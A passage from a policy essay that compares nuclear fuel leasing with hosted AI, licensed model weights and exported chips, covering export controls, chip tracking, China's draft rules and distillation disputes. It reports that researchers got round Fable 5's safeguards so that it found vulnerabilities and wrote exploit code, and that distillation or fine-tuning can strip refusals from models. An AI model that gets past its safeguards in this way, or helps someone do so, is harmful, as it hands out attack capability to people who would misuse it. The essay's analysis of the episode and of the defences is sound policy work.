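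The accumulated fuel is now a subject of dispute. Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues in the center's *Something to Talk About* that it contains enough plutonium for more than 200 weapons. The arithmetic is plausible. If spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, 210 tons would contain 2,100 kilograms, or more than 10 kilograms for each of 200 weapons. Sokolski also claims that Iran could build a first bomb from this plutonium as quickly as from its enriched uranium.

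That second claim is more doubtful. Iran would need a reprocessing plant and would have to remove fuel that the IAEA monitors, and this is highly unlikely, according to the analysis in The Moscow Times. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi also thinks critics have overstated the danger. Sokolski wants closer monitoring and wants the fuel removed on the terms Russia first proposed, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards*. Removing the fuel would settle the question whoever is right about the speed, but it would require Iran's cooperation, a safe route and a Russian government that still wanted the fuel.

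### The leasing proposals of the 2000s

Iran's enrichment program revived interest in leasing. If suppliers guaranteed fuel and took it back after use, a country with a few reactors would have no economic need for enrichment or reprocessing. An expert group convened by the IAEA discussed such an arrangement in 2005. In 2006 the Bush administration announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, under which a small group of supplier countries would provide fuel to other countries and eventually take back the spent fuel.

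The partnership's formal membership grew quickly, from five countries (the United States, China, France, Japan and Russia) to 20 by the end of 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. That year the Department of Energy offered four industrial groups up to $16 million for technical studies and made another $20 million available to study possible sites for the plants.

However, the United States had no means of handling the fuel it proposed to take back. The plan depended on new reprocessing plants and on special reactors to burn plutonium and other long-lived elements, and neither was ready for commercial use. In 2007 a National Academies committee advised against going ahead at the planned pace, and Congress provided less than half the money requested for 2008. Critics also feared that reviving American reprocessing would encourage other countries to start their own.

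Potential customers objected instead to a permanent division between countries that could enrich uranium and countries that could only lease fuel. The offer of take-back might have persuaded some of them to accept this division, but a new reactor can run for 60 years, and a customer would have to trust every American government in that period to keep taking the fuel back. The Off-Site Fuels Policy had lapsed after 30 years, even though it involved only small amounts of fuel.

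The Obama administration canceled the environmental review of the American plants in 2009, and the partnership continued under another name as a forum for discussion. Russia continued to offer take-back with its reactors and signed a return agreement with Bangladesh in 2017. Among the international proposals, a fuel bank in Kazakhstan made the most progress, and the IAEA stocked it with low-enriched uranium in 2019. A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails, but it has to find its own place for the spent fuel.

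## What a recipient holds under hosted AI, transferred weights and exported chips

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi wants to use an American AI model to summarize patient records. The developer can run the model as a hosted service or send the hospital the weights. Alternatively, the hospital can buy or rent chips and run an open-weight model. The hospital gets its summaries in all three cases, but what it holds afterwards and how the supplier can stop further use depend on the arrangement.

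### What a hosted service leaves with the user

With a hosted service, the hospital's software sends each request over the internet to the provider's data center, usually through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to use another. Each request includes a key that identifies the hospital's account. The provider checks the account and may screen the request for prohibited uses. Chips that already hold the weights in memory then produce the answer, and the provider sends it back. The data center may be in a third country, since a large provider can route requests to wherever it has spare capacity unless the contract names a region.

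Afterwards, the summary is the only thing the hospital has from the provider. The hospital can save every answer it receives, but it needs the provider to generate new ones.

The provider can log who sent a request, when, and what it contained. How much it keeps depends on the contract and privacy law, and some providers agree to delete the text of business customers' requests. A provider that charges by use still has to measure that use to bill for it. The AEC also needed figures for billing, but under the 1970 lease it got them from Japan twice a year, whereas a hosted provider makes its own measurements.

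The provider can also learn much more from these logs than the AEC learned from its lessees' reports on power levels and fuel. Requests to an AI model may contain medical records or drafts of government policy, so a foreign government may have good reason to refuse a hosted service even if it trusts that the supply will continue.

The provider can limit how many requests an account makes, refuse certain subjects, block whole countries, replace the model with another version or retire it. These changes need no cooperation from the user and can take effect within minutes. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. The adapted weights normally stay on the provider's computers, so a customer that loses the service loses the adapted model too.

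### What passes with the weights

The weights of a large model make a big file, but it is easy to move. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, according to Rong Zhihui's 2026 Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. At one byte per number, the file would be 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about three and a half hours.

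Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, because the chips normally have to hold all the weights in memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding this model would take at least 12 of them, and serving many users at once would take more. A hospital with the file but no such chips would still depend on somebody else's computers.

A recipient that has both the model's weights and the chips no longer needs the developer to run the model. It can disconnect the machines from the internet and send no logs to anyone. It can fine-tune the model, compress it to run on fewer chips, or train it to stop refusing dangerous tasks. A licence can forbid all of this, but the developer has no routine way to check whether the recipient complies.

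The licence can also require the recipient to delete the weights on a certain date. An inspector could confirm that the weights were gone from a particular drive, but not that the recipient had no copy elsewhere. The AEC had an easier task at Petten, where the Netherlands was to receive about 5 kilograms of uranium and return about 4. If the Dutch had kept some back, the returned fuel would have come up short. Copying a file leaves the original complete, so a recipient could return or delete the full set of weights and still have a copy. Searching for copies would not help much, since a recipient could encrypt a copy or change a few of its numbers so that it no longer matched the original.

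A developer can make small, distinctive changes to each licensee's copy. If a copy turned up in public, the developer would know who had leaked it, much as records can tie a stolen fuel rod to a reactor. But seizing one copy of a leaked file does not remove the others, whereas the police who seized the rod in Italy took it away from the criminals for good.

Ownership of weights is also less certain than ownership of uranium. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a file of learned numbers, so developers rely heavily on contracts and trade-secret law, and a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public. Some developers deliberately give up most of their rights. DeepSeek, for example, released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies. Meta has no practical way to recall downloaded copies of Llama 2. Users in more than 150 countries have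 downloaded it and similar models hundreds of millions of times, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Data centers abroad and licensed operators

Some forms of supply fall between these two. For example, a provider can build its own data center in Kenya and run the model there. The hospital's records then stay in the country, but the hospital still holds only the answers, and the provider can limit or end the service.

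The Kenyan government, however, would have power over the building. It could send in the police, cut off the electricity or put pressure on the provider's local staff. The provider's position would be similar to the AEC's in 1965, when the fuel for Uruguay's reactor was stored in Montevideo but still in American custody.

Weights are easier than uranium to protect in an emergency. The provider can encrypt them on disk, keep the key in another country and send it only when the machines start up. In 1975 two scientists had to fly to Dalat and pack the reactor's fuel by hand, but a provider could erase its weights remotely if it acted before anyone copied them from the running machines. The chips would stay behind, and the host government could use them for another model.

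The developer could instead license the weights to a local operator, such as a Kenyan cloud company, which would hold them and serve the hospital. The licence could specify the site, forbid changes to the model, require logs, allow audits and end on a fixed date. This is the closest AI equivalent to a fuel lease. Israel's government was responsible for leased uranium even if a private organization ran the reactor, and a developer or its government could ask Kenya's government for a similar guarantee.

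To avoid relying entirely on promises, the developer could insist on hardware that decrypts the weights only inside the processor, after checking that it is running approved software. The developer could issue keys that expire every month, so the operator would need new ones much as a reactor needs new fuel. But the operator would have the machines in its own building, with plenty of time to attack them, and might have its government's help.

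Even leading developers have had difficulty securing weights. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own dishonest employees. Stopping a capable government requires a higher level. Companies may have improved since then, but each additional operator holding the weights gives thieves another target.

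### Chips for sale and for rent

A foreign buyer of AI chips gets both title and custody. It can use the chips to run any model whose weights it has, or to train a new one, and the sale itself gives the seller no control over the models that run on them. India had similar freedom with its CIRUS reactor, which it fueled partly with its own uranium.

With rented chips, by contrast, the data center operator keeps the hardware and the customer uses it over the internet. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rental. One gives the customer direct use of the hardware, which suits technically advanced users who want to develop new kinds of models. The other supplies ready-made tools for building applications. In both cases the operator can adjust or withdraw access as needed.

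But a customer that rents chips to train a model can download the finished weights, and ending the rental afterwards does not affect them. The operator may not know what the customer trained, because it can bill by the number of chips and hours without inspecting the work.

The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in 2022 but took longer to address ways around the restrictions. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that selling advanced chips to any company with a parent headquartered in China required a licence, even if the company itself was elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought chips without licences for 18 months through subsidiaries outside China, though Trump administration officials disputed that this loophole had ever existed.

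A Chinese company could still rent American chips in a third country. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around the existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It also applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of these places.

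The rule depends on who is using the chips as well as where they are. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). This is difficult if a customer hides its owner behind a chain of companies. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models.

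The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary thought chips in those countries were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying end users headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The United States would still not have custody of those chips, but its courts would have jurisdiction over their owner.

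### Checking where the chips are

Estimates of smuggling explain the interest in checking on exported chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips may have reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to work from the schemes investigators have discovered. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of them can divert the shipment.

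Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who had studied ways to locate chips alongside two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The three researchers considered several kinds of inspection, inventory software and various ways for a chip to report its position, looking for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only two met all four criteria: inspecting the chips in person and timing signals sent to them.

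In the timing method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. A reply from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot be made to travel faster.

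Timing a chip's replies to check its location works only if the replies come from that chip. Each chip needs a secret key to sign its replies, and a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a substitute in Singapore to answer for it. If a smuggler disconnected the chip instead, investigators would have a reason to visit but would not know where to look. A congested network can also slow replies.

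Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of in-person inspection and timing. Inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. He nonetheless said that timing has serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on a suspicious reply.

No general requirement for location checks was in force in November 2026. The proposed Chip Security Act would make the commerce secretary require a mechanism to detect diverted chips, which could be physical inspection, attestation by the company or signal timing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative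 Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, as Iraq's plan to work between regular inspections showed. The bill also gives the secretary up to a year to introduce the requirement. Congress was considering including the Act in the annual defence bill.

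The requirement Rehman quotes is for verifying whether somebody has diverted a chip. It would not let the seller switch off the chip remotely or limit what it computes. Location checks also do not show who is using a chip, so one that never left an approved data center in Malaysia could still be training a model for a customer in Shenzhen. American officials need information about customers to detect such use, which is why the November rule emphasizes due diligence so heavily.

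### The terms of a fuel lease and their AI equivalents

The table compares a typical lease of research fuel with the three basic forms of AI supply. The licensed weights are from a model the developer has not published, and the chips are sold.

| | Leased research fuel | Hosted service | Licensed weights | Exported chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | US government | Provider | Developer, though its legal rights are less certain | Buyer |
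| Custody | Foreign holder | Provider | Foreign licensee | Buyer |
| Quantity cap | Usually 6 kg of U-235 in use | Limits on requests | Contract can limit copies, but they are hard to count | Number of chips in the export licence |
| Need for resupply | New fuel as the old burns up | Every request | None, except for newer versions | None until chips fail or fall behind |
| Inspection | Reports, audits and visits | Provider's own logs | Audits, if the licence allows them | Visits, and possibly location checks |
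| Ban on alteration | No tampering with spent fuel; blending often needed consent | User cannot reach the weights | Contract can forbid it, but breaches are hard to detect | Few limits on the software |
| Return | Required after use | Nothing to return | Licensee can promise deletion but cannot readily prove it | Not normally required |
| By-products | Plutonium, inside the fuel | Answers, which the user keeps | Answers and modified models | Any models trained on the chips |
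| Remedy for breach | End the lease, demand the fuel or payment | Cut off access | Sue, and withhold newer versions | Prosecute, and refuse further sales |

The hosted service gives the supplier the strongest position on most of these terms. The supplier can enforce the cap itself without inspections, and it does not have to recover the weights because it never sent them. The AEC would have had as much control only if the reactor had been in the United States.

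"Leasing" is a poor description of a hosted service because the provider keeps both title and custody. Under a fuel lease, the United States kept title but gave up custody, which caused most of its difficulties. A hosted provider is more like a power company that runs a reactor at home and sells electricity across the border. The customer gets electricity but never has any uranium, and the company can stop the supply without recovering anything.

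Hosted AI differs from electricity in two ways. The AI provider can often read the customer's request, while a power company knows how much electricity a factory uses but not what the factory makes. A model's answers can also pass on some of its abilities, because another developer can use them to train its own model, a process called distillation, whereas electricity does not contain the design of the power station.

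Licensed weights are more like leased fuel, since the holder has custody and the supplier keeps whatever title the law recognizes. But weights do not wear out with use and a licensee can copy them freely, so a license lacks the fuel lease's strongest controls. Reactors used up their fuel, so operators had to keep returning to the AEC for more. A 6-kilogram limit on uranium at Petten was effective because uranium cannot be copied.

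Chips share more of uranium's useful properties. They are separate objects an inspector can count, and nobody can copy one without a very advanced factory. They also lose value as they wear out and better ones appear. A supplier could lease chips abroad under terms much like those of 1955, with a cap on quantity, regular inspections and a return date. When the lease ended, the supplier could count the returned chips to confirm that the lessee had kept none.

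But a lessee that returned its chips would keep any models it had trained on them, so the return would prevent only future use of the chips. By contrast, a research reactor's plutonium formed inside the fuel, so the AEC got the plutonium too when a country returned the spent fuel elements.

Toll enrichment is a better parallel for chip rental. The AEC's customers brought their own uranium and took home a more dangerous material. A customer that rents chips supplies its own data and software, pays for the computing and takes home a trained model. In both cases the supplier has most of its influence before the work is finished. The AEC required an agreement for cooperation before it would enrich a foreign customer's uranium, and BIS now requires a licence for the chips that do the computing. The AEC knew what enrichment it was selling, but a data center operator may have to ask customers what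 they are using the chips for.

### China's draft controls

China has proposed rules that treat hosting a technology and handing it over as legally different. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry and its science and technology ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment.

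In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson explained how China's technology export rules would apply to AI models. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers counts as an export, but providing it through an API, app or website does not. The spokesperson also excluded lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

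A Chinese company that puts a restricted model in its own cloud abroad falls in between. The ministry considers this risk relatively controllable and would allow automatic licences. The American exception for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and elsewhere follows similar reasoning. Both governments worry less about equipment or models abroad when one of their own companies has custody.

According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. It would set separate conditions for models trained on data that China classes as important, and prohibit exports of models trained on China's most sensitive "core" data.

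These thresholds cover some well-known models, but the restriction largely wouldn't apply to open ones. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, and their open versions would be exempt because the technology is already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten and would also be exempt. ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it would not be exempt because its developer has kept the weights private. New open releases would generally get automatic licences.

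A Kenyan cloud company could therefore download an open Chinese model freely, while ERNIE's developer would need a licence to install its model for the same company. This is an odd way to prevent dangerous uses, since anyone can get a published model, while a licensed one may have a single careful user. It makes more sense if Beijing also wants Chinese models to spread abroad. The ministry did say that one purpose was to stop misuse, and the proposed prohibitions include technology for automatically generating malicious software.

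The government has also required companies to register certain exports while it finishes the rules. Registration covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use there and changes that put its owner under foreign control. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

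The provision on foreign control follows a recent case. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it was independent again. The planned purchase of the technology's owner was enough for China to object, even if no foreign customer received a copy of the technology.

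China may yet restrict hosted services too. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about possible limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft does not include such limits.

### Proposals for sharing AI internationally

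Researchers who want poorer countries to benefit from AI have proposed several of these forms. Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished models, or the money that AI earns. Their options for access include hosted services and open weights, with subsidies or lower prices for users who could not otherwise pay, and they do not recommend a single form.

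Price is an obstacle to access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, everywhere. That was more than a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries, which the World Bank defined as those with an average of $1,145 or less. Governments could finance access but have done little. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved almost $8 million for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In 1963 the United States was prepared to lend India up to $80 million for one power station, at Tarapur.

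The report also suggests pooling chips, as European countries pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or subsidizing rented computing. The subsidizing government could increase or reduce access as needs changed, and the recipient would not have to invest in hardware. But that flexibility can hurt the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use AI sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests.

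The best form of access therefore depends on why a country wants AI. If it mainly wants better hospitals and schools, a cheap hosted service may be enough. If it wants to decide for itself how to use and change the technology, it needs weights and the chips to run them. A supplier that hopes to influence the country prefers to provide a hosted service, because that is the easiest to withdraw.

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), a paper hosted by the University of Oxford, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues try to combine three aims: redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and building local capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two conflict when a useful model is also dangerous. Transferring its weights would build more local capacity than hosting it, but would make it harder to control.

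Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments would begin by giving every chip an identity number and entering it in a register. They would then add records of each change of custody, random audits and security features on the chips. He argues that chips are a good point of control because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

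His plan assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. It is also better suited to controlling new training than finished weights, which a country could run on far fewer chips.

Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. The project could give members direct access to the finished model from its own data centers, or transfer the weights to licensed operators in each country. With direct access, a member that fell out with the United States might suddenly lose the model. Licensed transfer would protect it from that, but a thief would need only one copy of the weights, so the project would be only as secure as its least secure operator.

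## How hosted access leaks, is cut off and is replaced

A provider that hosts its model keeps the weights, but a rival developer can train on the model's answers. The provider or its government can end the service within hours. How much a cut-off achieves depends on what else the customer can use.

### What leaves with the answers

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and the technique is not illegal. The dispute is about developers using a competitor's model as the teacher. OpenAI's terms restrict developing competing models from its models' answers, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not allow customers to train competing systems without permission.

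Even a few thousand answers from a hosted model can be useful for training another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, and company and government documents. In a project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was saving money, since a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then keep using it.

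Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer who uses it still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A thief who stole the weights would have the whole model at once, so a provider that keeps custody of them still protects a good deal.

However, a student model trained by distillation may not keep the teacher's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillation allowed foreign developers to strip out security protocols. The student's developer chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. The provider's screening still helps, because the student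 cannot learn directly from answers the provider withheld.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. Google described a separate attempt involving 100,000 requests. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could exceed. The provider therefore has to identify which accounts belong together to notice such a campaign.

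On 8 September America's NSA, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar accusation in a joint advisory, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to MeriTalk. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They also said the companies had broken the providers' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies inferred from the scale of the activity that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy, CyberScoop reports.

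China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use everywhere, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its researchers' use of American models.

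The commerce ministry had a point about the technique, but the Americans also objected to how the companies got access. The agencies accused the Chinese companies of evading restrictions on hosted models, whereas anyone may download an open Chinese model, and its licence may permit distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials had warned Chinese officials that some of this might be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

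The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Testing this would mean comparing a leading Chinese model with a version trained without answers from American models, which only its developer could easily do. The documents Reuters found show that distillation is common in China, but not how much it has improved the best models.

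### Model answers and plutonium

A model's answers, like the plutonium in reactor fuel, are a product of ordinary use that can serve a purpose the supplier did not intend. Both need further processing, the plutonium in a reprocessing plant and the answers on a developer's chips. The providers' terms resemble consent rights, since the customer keeps the answers but needs permission to train a competing model on them.

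The AEC could require the return of spent fuel with the plutonium still in it. But answers from a hosted AI service reach the customer ready to use, and the customer can copy them, while the provider cannot get them back.

The AEC could also estimate a reactor's plutonium from its power records, and it knew that a few kilograms were enough for a bomb. An AI provider knows exactly how many answers it has sent, but an answer that will train a student model may look just like one that helps a programmer. No fixed number of answers is enough to produce a rival model, so the provider has no obvious level at which to set a cap.

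The provider has the advantage of seeing requests as they arrive. A note by the French AI and Digital Council, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 automatically slowed down during repeated attempts to create a student model. By contrast, the AEC could not make a reactor at Petten produce less plutonium while it was running.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

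The government learned of the Amazon report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic controlled every account but had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

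Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

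Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic could apply the classifier to every user at once because nobody else had the weights.

The danger may have been small, since Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Commerce Department had no power to switch it off. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the government reversed itself because such a restriction is hard to sustain when others offer similar abilities. That may be part of the reason, but the government lifted the controls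 only after Anthropic added the new safeguard.

### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the law supported this. The department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

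Another difficulty was that Anthropic had not obviously exported anything. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users received answers and never saw the weights. The department's export control bureau, BIS, had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said potential access to technology was not a release.

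The government could argue that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release. The essay counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rule on foreigners inside the United States covers the source code but not the finished program. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a controlled release. This is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, though Congress could write new ones for hosted models. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

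Under China's October draft, by contrast, providing a restricted model through an API would not count as an export. For 19 days, the United States controlled two of its hosted models more strictly than China now proposes to control its own.

The procedure was also much quicker than the one for nuclear fuel. Before the United States shipped fuel to Tarapur in 1980, the NRC, the president and both houses of Congress had considered the export. In 2026 one department acted by private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review or needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks. Members of both parties questioned his agency's approach, and Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

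Kessler added that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign politicians treated the withdrawal as proof that Washington could switch off technology their countries relied on. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and said countries would be at fault if they did not now diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The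 episode also revived the debate in India, according to Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*.

The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Businesses that had built the model into their own software had to find every place they used it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some systems might have switched to the newest model automatically, and advised companies to check contracts, data rules and test requirements before moving the work to another model.

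The practical losses were probably modest, because few customers could have come to depend on models that had been out for three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked. But a similar order could cover a model that hospitals had used for years, and foreign governments reacted to that possibility. The French council cited earlier cases, including Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order.

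G7 leaders were meeting at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, so the subject also came before them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them on the last day to discuss access to the most advanced models, according to the G7 Research Group.

### How far behind the substitutes are

A customer that loses a hosted model can switch to another provider or run an open-weight model. Researchers often express the difference in quality between open and closed models as a delay. An open model that is three months behind performs about as well as the best closed models did three months earlier.

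Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated the delay from benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI had found a delay of six to seven months in cybersecurity, the only field covered by its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

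These figures measure different abilities at different times, so they do not show that the gap halved between October and December. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's test in June used a third method, giving several models the same task. It showed no gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7, but it covered only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and a harder task might have shown one.

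A model three months behind may be adequate for a hospital that summarizes patient records, but a six-month lag could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

The same delay limits what a supplier can achieve by keeping custody. If the gap in cybersecurity stays at six or seven months, an ability offered only through a hosted service will be available in a downloadable model about half a year later. That gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities, but it does not permanently keep the ability from foreign users. Nuclear suppliers had much longer, because a country needed many years to build its own enrichment plant.

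Open-weight models still depend partly on hosted ones. If the American official who spoke to Reuters was right about distillation, cutting off Chinese developers would remove some of their training material, and the gap might widen. If engineering and algorithms matter more, a cut-off would barely affect the substitutes and would mainly hurt ordinary customers.

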